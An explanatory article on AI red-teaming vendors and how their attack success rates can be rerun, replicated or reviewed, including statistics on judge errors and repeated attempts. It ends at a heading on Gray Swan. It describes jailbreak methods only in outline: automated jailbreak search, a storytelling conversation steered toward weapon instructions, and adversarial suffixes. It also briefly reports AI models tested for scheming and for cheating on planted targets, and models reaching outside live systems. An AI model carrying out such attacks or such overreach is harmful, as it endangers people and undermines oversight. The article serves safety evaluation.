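# Commercial AI red-teaming vendors and the reproducibility of undisclosed safety tests

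## What AI red-teaming vendors sell, and what checking their results requires

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find ways to make it misbehave. The target is usually a large language model, a program that answers written instructions (prompts), or a product that runs on one, such as a customer-service chatbot. Developers, the companies that train and release the models, do much of this work themselves. They also buy red teaming from outside companies, called vendors, as do banks, retailers and other businesses that use the models. Some vendors have their own staff carry out the attacks, and others sell software that the customer runs.

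The results appear in marketing, in filings to regulators and in system cards, the documents in which developers report the safety testing of a new model. They often omit what someone else would need to check them, such as the prompts, the rules for scoring the answers and the number of attempts. There are legitimate reasons to withhold this material. Anyone who wants to misuse a model can use a published attack. A developer can train its next model to pass a published test without making the model any safer. A good collection of attacks is also part of what a vendor sells.

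### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the practice to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia's forces and red pieces for the enemy. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) instead traces the colour to Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In both accounts, some of an army's own people played the enemy and looked for weak points in its plans. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems, and by the 1990s other organisations were hiring "tiger teams" for similar work. Few people in AI knew the term when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming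 exercise to date.

Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teams mostly probe a finished model for flaws, whereas red teaming began as a way to question a whole plan from its earliest conception. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of computer-security red teaming and should borrow more of its methods. The field has no agreed scope or structure, so a customer who orders "red teaming" may get weeks of expert work or an afternoon of testing with a list of stock prompts.

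Three other kinds of check are similar to red teaming, and an example shows how they differ. Suppose an insurer's website has a chatbot that answers questions about policies and can look up a customer's claims. A red team talks to the chatbot and tries to make it misbehave, for instance by handing over another customer's claim. An input that gets the underlying model to do something its developer trained it to refuse is called a jailbreak.

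An evaluation is a planned measurement, usually on a fixed set of tasks. The insurer might ask the chatbot the same 500 questions before every update and count the wrong answers. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into the computer system around the model. The tester attacks the login page, the server and the claims database, then reports the weaknesses. An audit checks the insurer's statements or practices against stated criteria. If the insurer has told its regulator that it fixes every serious flaw within thirty days, the auditor asks for the records and may not use the chatbot at all.

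In practice these activities overlap. *AI security testing*, from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, treats penetration testing, checks of the model's normal performance and attacks on the model as parts of one job. A red team that runs a fixed list of attacks and reports the attack success rate (the share that worked) is doing an evaluation with hostile questions.

### The outside testers

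An outside tester is any person or organization, other than the developer, that tests a model. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) collects the usual complaints about leaving testing to developers: in-house teams often know too much about what they are testing, sort harms into the developer's own categories, and draw on too narrow a range of people.

**Specialist firms** work under contract for developers, often before a model's release. Irregular, which measures what models can do in cyberattacks, ran three sets of hacking tasks on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in the set that uses real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor. OpenAI summarised the findings in its system card. Irregular also published its own account, but left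 out technical details of the software flaws Astra discovered because some may still be unfixed in systems people use. Irregular has also worked for Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is scheming against its overseers, tested Astra too, according to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

**Software sellers** provide a tool that the customer's engineers run against their own chatbot. The tool sends attacks, scores the replies, and gives the customer a list of failures, which often nobody else sees. Promptfoo is a leading example. Toolradar, a software-review site, recommends it to engineering teams that want to test every code change, and notes that OpenAI bought the company in March 2026. Free programs such as Garak and PyRIT, both listed in OWASP's *AI Exchange*, do similar work. Gray Swan fits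 more than one category because it builds automated attack tools and also ran 1,810 selected attacks against Astra in collaboration with OpenAI.

Many buyers in this part of the market did not train the model they are testing and have little basis for judging a vendor. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* is a guide for them. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises the guide's warning signs, which include stock jailbreak collections passed off as original work, promises of complete coverage, and severity scores that the vendor cannot explain. OWASP treats reproducibility as essential and wants vendors to keep logs that let a customer replay an attack step by step.

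On **bounty platforms**, a sponsor names a target and pays outsiders a prize for attacks that work. HackerOne, which built its business on rewards for ordinary software flaws, has run such programmes for Anthropic. Developers also set up their own bounties. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), OpenAI offered $25,000 in April 2026 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 on biology, meaning a single prompt that would get answers to all five of its test questions. The sponsor receives a set of working attacks but little evidence of failed ones, since people who give up rarely file a report.

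**Data-labelling companies** hire people to write and grade material for training models. They sell attack-writing as a similar service, giving the developer prompts and graded answers in bulk. Scale AI, which supplied the platform for the 2023 DEF CON exercise, is one such company. Eliciting and reading harmful material strains the people who do it, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that the organisations behind red teaming owe them mental-health support as a matter of workplace safety.

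**Nonprofits** mostly offer expertise in a particular danger. SecureBio, which studies catastrophic biological risks, tested several versions of Astra on laboratory knowledge and longer biology tasks, and OpenAI published a summary. METR measures how well models carry out AI research on their own. Humane Intelligence works openly and with the general public. In late 2024 it enrolled 457 US residents in an exercise with the standards agency NIST. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get its facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers.

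**Government institutes** test models before and after release and report to the developer, sometimes with a public summary. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK institute's red team found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse. The jailbreak drew forbidden content from the model on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied.

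### Rerun, replication and confidential review

A vendor might tell the insurer that its chatbot disclosed other customers' claims in 40 of 200 attempts. The insurer or its regulator would want to know whether to believe this.

It could ask for a rerun, which repeats the test with the same materials on the same version of the model, in this case by sending the same 200 prompts and counting again. It could commission a replication, in which a new team tests the same claim with new materials, such as its own prompts to extract claims. Or it could arrange a confidential review, in which a qualified outsider inspects the vendor's prompts and logs without publishing them. Terms vary: *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, uses "replication testing" for a rerun and "methodology review" for something close to a confidential review.

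Each way of checking calls for different things from the original tester:

| | Rerun | Replication | Confidential review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The exact text, including every turn of a longer conversation | A description of the kind of attack; the new team writes its own | The exact text, for the reviewer's eyes only |
| Model version | The same one, still available to run | A named version, so that both teams are testing the same claim | A record of the version in the test |
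| Settings | Identical | A list, so that the teams can trace differences | A list, with evidence that the tester followed it |
| Number of attempts | Identical | Identical or convertible | Logs of every attempt, failures included |
| Judge | The same person, program or model | Any judge that applies the same definition of success | A sample of its decisions to check by hand |
| Scoring rules | The same rules | The same definition of success | The rules and the reasons for them |

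The model version causes the most trouble in practice, because developers constantly change their products and retire old versions. After the British institute broke GPT-5.5's cyber protections, OpenAI changed them and said that its own outside red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the fix. The institute's testers had the skill and the original attack, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that they could not properly test the final configuration before its release. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

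Settings are everything about how the model runs, including hidden instructions from the developer, access to tools or the internet, whether protective filters are on, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. SecureBio tested Astra's capabilities with OpenAI's filters off to see the most that the model could do. Asking the same questions with the filters on would not measure that. Mistakes over settings can also do real damage. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with Irregular left supposedly sealed test systems with live internet access.

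The number of attempts matters because a model may refuse a prompt nine times and comply on the tenth. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of a prompt that succeeds one time in a hundred. A tester who tries it once will almost certainly record a failure, but one who tries it 392 times, as in one study they examined, has a 98% chance of recording at least one success. They reran part of that study, using its 100 prompts on two of the same models, and found that the gain it had attributed to changes of settings came largely from trying each prompt many times with the randomness turned up. They could do this because the prompts and models were public, but they had to run the experiments again because reanalysing logged data was not enough. In the academic papers they reviewed, the definition of success was frequently ambiguous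 and the code for calculating it was often missing, so commercial secrecy is not the only obstacle to checking results.

Judges make mistakes, and more often on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an older Anthropic model, Claude 2.1, whose distinctive safe behaviour two automated judges frequently scored as harmful. A rerun with the same judge would reproduce that error. Reruns catch mistakes in carrying out a test and show whether a result depends on chance or on small changes of wording, but their main weakness is that they repeat any flaws in the test's design. They also never match the original result exactly. If the rerun on the insurer's chatbot gave 36 or 43 successes instead of 40, that would be ordinary variation.

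Replication is better at exposing a bad design, because the new team brings its own prompts and perhaps its own judge. It costs more, and when the two teams disagree it can be hard to tell why. A confidential review suits material that is too dangerous or too valuable to share widely. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company keeps its detailed scenarios for biological attacks out of its system cards and showed them to selected outside parties for feedback. A reviewer can see that a scoring rule is too lenient or that the prompts all resemble each other, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that reading about a test cannot catch errors that appear only when somebody runs it.

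### Why a flaw is easier to check than a clean result

How much of this apparatus a result needs depends on what the tester found. A vendor can prove that an attack works by giving the prompt to the developer, who runs it and reads the reply. The vendor can keep its methods secret, because it doesn't matter how it found the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof". One example shows that the flaw exists, but not how common it is. The developer has to test the same version of the model that the vendor attacked, and may have to run the prompt a dozen times because the model's answers vary randomly.

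This holds even when the public cannot examine the findings. Irregular reports that Astra found flaws in a widely used database system and an up-to-date phone. Irregular is disclosing the flaws to the makers of those products, who can check them and have good reason to do so.

A tester that finds no jailbreak has no successful attack to show the client. That result is only as informative as the search behind it, which depends on the number and kinds of attempts, the testers' skill, and their access to the model. A vendor could truthfully write "we found no jailbreak" after ten minutes of testing or after six weeks, and a client who sees only that sentence cannot tell which. The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws that reviewers identify in developers' safety arguments.

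In one passage of the Astra system card, OpenAI is careful not to overstate a test result. Its staff gave the model very hard hacking problems and planted a second, forbidden target nearby to see whether it would cheat. Astra never attacked the forbidden target. OpenAI adds that this does not establish that the model would respect every such boundary in real use, because the test covered two planted services in unusually difficult challenges and provides little evidence about other tasks.

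Similarly, the successes a judge misses are harder to catch than the ones it reports wrongly. Anyone who reads a harmless reply scored as a success can see the mistake, but a real success scored as a failure is grouped with the other failures, which readers of the final report never see.

Under certain conditions, a test in which every attack fails can put an upper limit on the attack success rate. Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts on the insurer's chatbot and none works. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. At p = 5%, that chance is about two in ten million, so a 5% success rate is not credible. At p = 0.1%, it is 74%, so the test cannot rule that rate out. By convention, statisticians set the limit at the value of p for which all the attempts would fail 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives p = 0.99%, the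 upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n for n attempts, which here gives 3/300, or 1%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. They advise using it for n above 30. With 10 attempts, the exact bound is 26%, while the rule gives 30%.

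If the true success rate were at the 1% bound, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 attempts with no successes. Serious failures can be rarer still. The Next Web reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in 2026 and found three incidents in which its models had reached the live systems of outside organisations. At that rate, more than 99% of 300-run samples would contain no such incident. The 1% bound also assumes that the judge detects every successful attack. If it misses half of them, 300 attempts with no detected success support a bound of only 2%.

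The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the probability of success stays constant, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a business-statistics textbook, explains. Red teaming can violate both assumptions. Suppose the 300 attempts are 10 tricks, each worded 30 ways. If the wordings of one trick tend to succeed or fail together, the team has closer to 10 independent trials than 300, and the bound is closer to 26% than 1%. The probability also changes when a human attacker learns from each refusal and adjusts the next attempt, or when the developer updates the model during testing.

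Even with both assumptions met, the 1% bound applies only to the kinds of attack that the team's 300 attempts sampled. If the team sent only single messages in English, it has learned next to nothing about long conversations, requests in Thai, or instructions hidden in a document for the chatbot to read. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing is in English. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a red team that a bank hires to test its physical security. Lockpicks help the team test the doors, but carrying them may expose the team when it tries to talk its way past the staff. If the team's tools do not match the bank's real priorities, the test can give the bank a false sense of security.

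No one knows how to draw a random sample from all possible attacks. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) compares this difficulty to one in ordinary software testing. Even a simple program has more possible paths than anyone can test, so a claim about its overall reliability rests on an assumption about how errors are spread over the untested paths. The paper applies the same reasoning to language models and points to a method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, which automatically searches for strings of text that get a range of models to comply with a forbidden request when added to the end of it. If 300 attacks written in ordinary prose had all failed the year before, that result would have put no limit on how often this attack would succeed.

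## DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5: what a vendor's attack success rate can show

When a well-known model comes out, several vendors attack it without being hired to and publish the results, often as a percentage. Two cases from 2025 drew wide coverage. Cisco, which sells network equipment and security software, reported a 100% attack success rate against the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Two smaller vendors, SPLX and NeuralTrust, reported failures of OpenAI's GPT-5 a day after its release.

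### Cisco's fifty requests

R1 made headlines in January 2025 because it rivalled OpenAI's best models and had reportedly cost only about $6 million to train. On 31 January, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a security test of it. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 requests for harmful content that researchers use to compare attacks. A program then searched for a jailbreak for each request. It found one for all 50, so the attack success rate, the share of requests for which it found a jailbreak, was 100%. The whole assessment cost less than $50. The team ran each model at temperature 0, the least random setting, used software to detect refusals, and had people verify the jailbreaks.

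Other models did better than DeepSeek R1. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives attack success rates of 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta's Llama 3.1 did only slightly better than R1, at 96%, according to Futurism. SecurityWeek reports that the comparison also included GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

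HarmBench supplied the harmful requests for the R1 test, and Cisco's program supplied the jailbreaks. Fortune (2025) wrongly reported, two days after the post, that the researchers had "bombarded" R1 with 50 common jailbreak prompts. The difference matters to anyone who wants to repeat the test, because the requests are public and the program is not. Cisco said the program resembled the one in its AI Defense product and went beyond an attack method the team had presented a year earlier, and it promised details in a later post. It did not say which 50 requests it had used, how many attempts the program could make on each, or how the software detected a refusal. One reader commented under the post to ask for detailed procedures "so we can reproduce the results".

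Testers can still attack the same version of R1 because it has open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained model and run it. A new team could draw its own requests from HarmBench and use its own attack program, but that would be a replication rather than an exact repeat of the original test. The comparison with o1 and Claude is harder to repeat because those models run only on their developers' servers.

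The closest thing to a replication is a test of a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test*, from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, reports success rates of 98% to 100% against the model in every area it covers, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked on it unchanged. These results support the general claim that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak, but they are not a check on Cisco's figure for R1.

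Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". One reader thought it more likely that DeepSeek had put little effort into safety in the first place, and another pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o had not done much better. These objections were reasonable, because Cisco had no version of R1 trained another way for comparison, and Llama's 96% attack success rate shows that a model from a far richer company can fail almost as badly.

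### GPT-5 on its second day

SPLX published *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) on 8 August 2025, the day after OpenAI released the model. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attacks on GPT-5 in each of three configurations: with no system prompt (the hidden instructions that a business gives a model before the user's first message), with a basic one, and with a "hardened" one from SPLX's own product. GPT-5 scored 11 out of 100 overall with no system prompt, 57 with the basic one and 55 with SPLX's. The older GPT-4o scored 29, 81 and 97 in the same configurations.

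SPLX published only one example of its attacks, and it did not publish the wording of its hardened prompt or explain its scoring. The overall score combines four categories: security, safety, trustworthiness, and "business alignment", which covers such things as staying on topic and not promoting competitors. A plain average of the category scores would be 61 for the basic prompt and 69 for the hardened one, but SPLX gave the basic prompt the higher overall score, so it must combine the categories in some other way. SPLX told readers that its hardening brings GPT-5 up to the standard that large businesses need, although the model's safety score fell from 57 to 52 with the hardened prompt.

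This test did draw a reply, reported in CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025). An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had tested GPT-5 with StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark for jailbreaks, and was continually improving its safeguards. Microsoft had already announced that its own red team found GPT-5 to be among OpenAI's safest models. Ante Gojsalic, SPLX's co-founder, called the model "terrible" and suggested that the two companies had run very specific tests of little relevance to industry. Nobody showed that the tests used the same attacks, settings or definition of failure, so all three companies could have reported their results accurately.

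NeuralTrust reported a successful attack on GPT-5 but no success rate. *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* (Jordà, 2025) describes a manual attack on a version called gpt-5-chat, in which the tester led the model through a conversation towards instructions for an incendiary weapon. NeuralTrust pursued only this objective and recorded the outcome as "Successful instance observed". Jordà called the results qualitative and left out the dangerous details. The post shows that the attack can work but not how often, because Jordà did not report how many conversations failed.

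### How 11 out of 100 became 89%

The best-known number from these tests, 89%, appears in neither vendor's post. Information Security Buzz reported that the unguarded GPT-5 "will fall for a whopping 89% of attacks", and explained that this corresponds to an overall score of 11%. Subtracting GPT-4o's score of 97 from 100 in the same way gave attackers a 3% success rate. But SPLX never said that its overall score was the percentage of attacks the model withstood, and the score also covers made-up facts and off-topic answers. A United Nations University page later reported that the model failed "89% of security tests". SPLX's score for security alone was 2.26, so the same subtraction would have given nearly 98%.

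Later, VentureBeat wrote that testing by SPLX and NeuralTrust had found an attack success rate of 89%, "dropping below 1% within two weeks of patching". Neither vendor's post contains the figure of below 1%, and neither could, because both are dated 8 August, the day after release. OpenAI may well have fixed the attacks that the vendors published, but without a record of who tested the patched model and with what, a reader has no reason to believe the later figure.

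VentureBeat also put the 89% in a table beside 4.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in a row for success on the first attempt. In VentureBeat's companion article, the label on that row adds that the figures are for coding. That is true of the Claude figure, which comes from the vendor Gray Swan's attacks on a coding system, but not of SPLX's 89%. The original table also gives Opus 4.5 a success rate of 0% after 200 attempts, a figure for tasks in which the model operates a computer. It could not come from the same test as the 4.7%, because the share of attacks that have worked at least once cannot fall as attempts accumulate. The companion article does warn that such figures measure different things.

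The three vendor tests leave an outsider with the following:

| | Cisco on DeepSeek R1 | SPLX on GPT-5 | NeuralTrust on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Source and number of requests, temperature, definition of the rate, cost | Approximate number of attacks, three configurations, category scores, one example | Name of the model, general technique, edited extracts |
| Not disclosed | Attack program, choice of 50 requests, attempts per request, rules for detecting refusals | Nearly all the attacks, hardened prompt, judge, formula for the overall score | Full conversation, number of failed attempts, exact version |
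| Rerun now | Possible for R1 if Cisco supplied its materials | Impossible without SPLX's materials and the original version | Impossible without the full conversation and the original version |

GPT-5's changing versions are a serious obstacle to reproducing an attack. In an addendum to the model's system card, OpenAI compares the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default GPT-5 with an updated one that it launched on 3 October, after work to improve its answers to people in distress. The public knew both as GPT-5. A tester who repeated an August attack in October and got a refusal could not tell whether the original claim was wrong or OpenAI had changed the model. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) left commercial models out of their study, *A Coin Flip for Safety*, partly because developers update or withdraw them without notice. They add that sending harmful requests to such models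 often gets the researcher's account suspended.

A developer's own scores also become harder to compare over time. In an update to its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones because its policies, graders and test questions change.

The tests are also advertisements, which helps explain why vendors publish them so fast and with so little detail. Cisco's post recommends third-party protective software, which Cisco sells. SPLX's post ends by offering a free scan, and NeuralTrust's recommends red teaming and a security gateway above a button for booking a demonstration. Tenable, another security company, announced that it had jailbroken GPT-5 within 24 hours of the launch. Publishing early attracts attention. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, logged NeuralTrust's single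 success under the title *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025). A careful measurement published a month later, or a report that the model held up well, would have been less likely to get such attention.

Still, unsolicited tests have one advantage over commissioned ones because the developer does not choose the tester or approve the text. SPLX could call GPT-5 nearly unusable for businesses while Microsoft was praising it. The vendor's commercial motive is a reason to ask for the method, but it is not by itself evidence that the result is false.

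### What the percentage estimates

Even if Cisco and SPLX had published everything, readers would still have to work out what their numbers measure. Chouldechova and colleagues approach this problem through measurement theory, the branch of social science that deals with how to quantify things like intelligence or democracy. They begin with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These percentages describe only the patients in the trial. The broader claim that the new treatment is better for patients in general would not be justified if the researchers had followed one group for three years and the other for two. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often make the same mistake.

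Their remedy is to define what a test is about before running it. They call this definition a threat model, borrowing a term from computer security, and give it three parts:

- The success criteria state exactly which replies count as a failure of the model.
- The goal distribution describes the harmful requests an attacker might make, and how common each kind is.
- The conditions cover what the attacker knows and can do, such as how many attempts are allowed and whether the attacker can see the model's inner workings.

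With all three fixed, an attack on a goal drawn from the distribution has a definite probability of success, α. The attack success rate estimates α, much as a poll estimates an election result. The test prompts are the sample, and the judge applies the success criteria, though imperfectly. The name is a little misleading, because the rate often counts goals that the attacker reached rather than attacks that worked. Cisco's rate counted goals, so a request that took the program twenty attempts would count the same as one that took a single attempt.

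Comparing two rates requires that the probabilities behind them be worth comparing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and that each rate be a sound measurement of its own probability, which is measurement validity. VentureBeat's table lacks conceptual coherence, so its 89% and 4.7% would not be comparable even if both were perfectly accurate.

Cisco's 50 successes in 50 attempts put a high lower bound on the true success rate. If that rate is p, the chance of 50 successes in a row is p^50. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 0.05^(1/50), or 94.2%, so the test supports a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 94%. This is the rule of three applied to failed attacks. (The bound rises to nearly 95% if one allows for Cisco having drawn its 50 requests from a list of only 400.) The result is strong evidence about HarmBench's requests under Cisco's attack program, settings and judge. It does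 not cover other kinds of requests, or a product that puts filters around R1.

The sample is also too small to show that R1 is more vulnerable than Llama. Llama's 96% rate means that it refused two of the 50 requests. If the two models were equally vulnerable, and each refusal was equally likely to come from either model, both would come from Llama one time in four. The gap between R1 and o1, with 50 successful attacks against 13, is far too large to be due to chance.

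A sample of prompts can also misrepresent its goal distribution. A well-known study tested models on 160 supposedly harmful prompts and concluded that they were especially weak on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political prompts against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be allowed. A model that answered all ten would have had an attack success rate of 100% on these prompts with only one clear violation.

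Test conditions can change the attack success rate just as much. Conley and Chang (2026), writing for Cisco itself in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models with both single prompts and conversations in which the attacker adapts to each reply. The success rate was higher in conversations than on single prompts for GPT-5.4 (24.7% versus 2.7%) and Gemini 3 Pro (73% versus 18%), but 35 points lower for Amazon's Nova Lite. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its rate in conversations from 88% to 43%. They conclude that a single-prompt rate may be too little to base a safety decision on. Cisco's 2025 headline about R1 reported one rate for one configuration.

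### What a hundred attempts do to a rate

Of all the test conditions, the number of attempts most easily distorts a comparison. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success on every prompt, an attacker who tries each prompt 100 times will succeed at least once on about 99.4% of the prompts. A vendor could truthfully report the model's attack success rate as 5% or as 99.4%.

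A reader also can't convert between the single-attempt and 100-attempt rates without knowing how success rates vary across prompts. Suppose instead that half the prompts succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. The single-attempt average is still 5%, but after 100 attempts the rate levels off at about 50%, because nearly all the prompts in the first half have succeeded and none in the second half can. A tester needs the results for each prompt to distinguish the two models, and vendors seldom publish them.

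This was behind the results of the study with 392 attempts per prompt that Chouldechova and colleagues partly reran. The study varied the settings that control how a model picks its words and reported success on 89% of prompts, against 31% for a rival method that was given only one reply per prompt. For the rerun, Chouldechova and colleagues used two Llama 2 models and collected 49 replies to each prompt under each of 49 settings. The success rate for single replies stayed at around 20% across settings, except at the highest temperatures. When a prompt counted as a success if any of its 49 replies succeeded, the rate rose with temperature.

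At higher temperatures, many prompts became slightly less likely to succeed, while others rose from practically zero to a little above it. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but they raised the any-success rate a great deal, because a prompt that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries, compared with no chance for a prompt at zero.

They then tested whether jailbreaks work better than repeating the same request. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods against Llama 2, the best had a success rate of 88%, give or take four points, and most of the others were below 60%. Sending each unaltered request 50 times at a very high temperature succeeded on 83% of the requests. The two tests did not use identical judges, so the five-point gap means little, but a vendor that advertises a sophisticated attack should at least show that it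 outperforms repeating the original request.

Plain persistence is also an imperfect yardstick, because a model at a very high temperature sometimes produces nonsense, which a poor judge can mistake for compliance.

### Judges that disagree

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the damage a judge can do. If the judge catches a share TPR of real successes (the true positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of failures (the false positive rate), then on average

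reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose a judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones, and the model's true attack success rate is 2%. In 1,000 attempts, the judge would flag 18 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures. The reported success rate would be 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes would be false. Small false positive rates matter most for the safest models, because almost every attack on them is a failure that the judge might misclassify.

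Repeated attempts make this worse. If the same judge scores 100 replies from a model that never complies, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one reply 99.4% of the time. If one flagged reply counts as a successful attack, the model's measured attack success rate would be close to 100%.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without a jailbreak. When they tried each request once, none of their three judges found a success. When they sent each request 100 times at an ordinary temperature, a judge that looks only for stock phrases of refusal reported success on all 50, while a language model following StrongREJECT's scoring instructions reported 25. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request, but the 25 successes are still a reason not to trust a single refusal.

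The gap was wider for an attack that puts the request into a language the model knows poorly. Across three models, the phrase-matching judge put the attack's success rate at 96.0%, a judge model trained on human preferences at 62.7%, and the StrongREJECT-style judge at 2.7%. The attack ranked first of eight under two judges and last under the third. The team read 50 replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. No judge was always the strictest. On a different attack, the judge trained on human preferences reported no successes, while the StrongREJECT-style judge reported a 37% success rate. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for each reply, so they could not say how often each judge was wrong.

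*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges' verdicts with human labels for 596 replies, each of which three people had marked as harmful or not. One judge was a classifier built for the task, and three were small general-purpose models instructed to grade replies. The last column of the table gives the attack success rate on those 596 replies based on each judge's verdicts, derived from Gao's error figures.

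| Judge | Share of harmful replies it caught | Share of its flags that were right | Rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

A vendor with a product to sell could make the same model look dangerous or nearly safe by choosing from this list. The general-purpose judges were also easy to mislead. When Gao put one sentence of refusal before a harmful reply and left the rest unchanged, their verdicts changed in 39% to 88% of cases. Larger commercial models might do better, as might these models with more careful instructions, but Gao tested neither.

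Schwinn and colleagues report worse results for automatic judges. They compared four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels for replies from four models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard because it contained only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. The judges would presumably do better on the plain refusals that make up most of a real test, but the flagged replies determine the attack success rate. The team also found that much of the apparent success of some attacks came from judge errors, especially for attacks that generate thousands of replies and keep the one that scores highest.

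Different judges can even reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a success rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%. Equal accuracy on both models is no protection. In one of their examples, two models each have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistake on each. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, a manual check suggested that automatic scoring had penalised Claude's nuanced refusals compared with OpenAI's blunter ones, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

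The same problem probably affects GPT-5's results. OpenAI writes in the system card that it trained the model to give "safe completions", answers that help as far as its safety policy allows, rather than simply comply or refuse. A judge that looks for refusals would count a harmless general answer as a successful attack. SPLX mentioned the new training in its post but did not say how its judge handles such answers, so misjudged answers could account for some of the model's low score.

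One way to handle this is to use several judges and publish all their results. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, does this after finding that its judges agreed only moderately on individual replies. It takes less work to have people label a sample of the replies and publish the judge's error rates, as Gao recommends. If those error rates hold for the model under test, readers can use the formula above to estimate the true attack success rate from the reported one.

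Cisco's reporting has improved since the R1 test, except on how attacks are judged. Conley and Chang give sample sizes and margins of error, and warn that the team chose its prompts partly because they tend to work, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. They took the verdicts on whether each attack succeeded from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them, and do not say how many came from software and how many from people.

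## Gray Swan: public scores from private test questions

Cisco and SPLX each tested a model that was in the news. Gray Swan, a company in Pittsburgh, runs the same tests on dozens of models and publishes the scores, but keeps most of the questions secret. It discloses more about its methods than Cisco and SPLX did, so its work is a good case for asking how much a vendor can withhold and still publish a trustworthy score.

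### From prize money to a leaderboard

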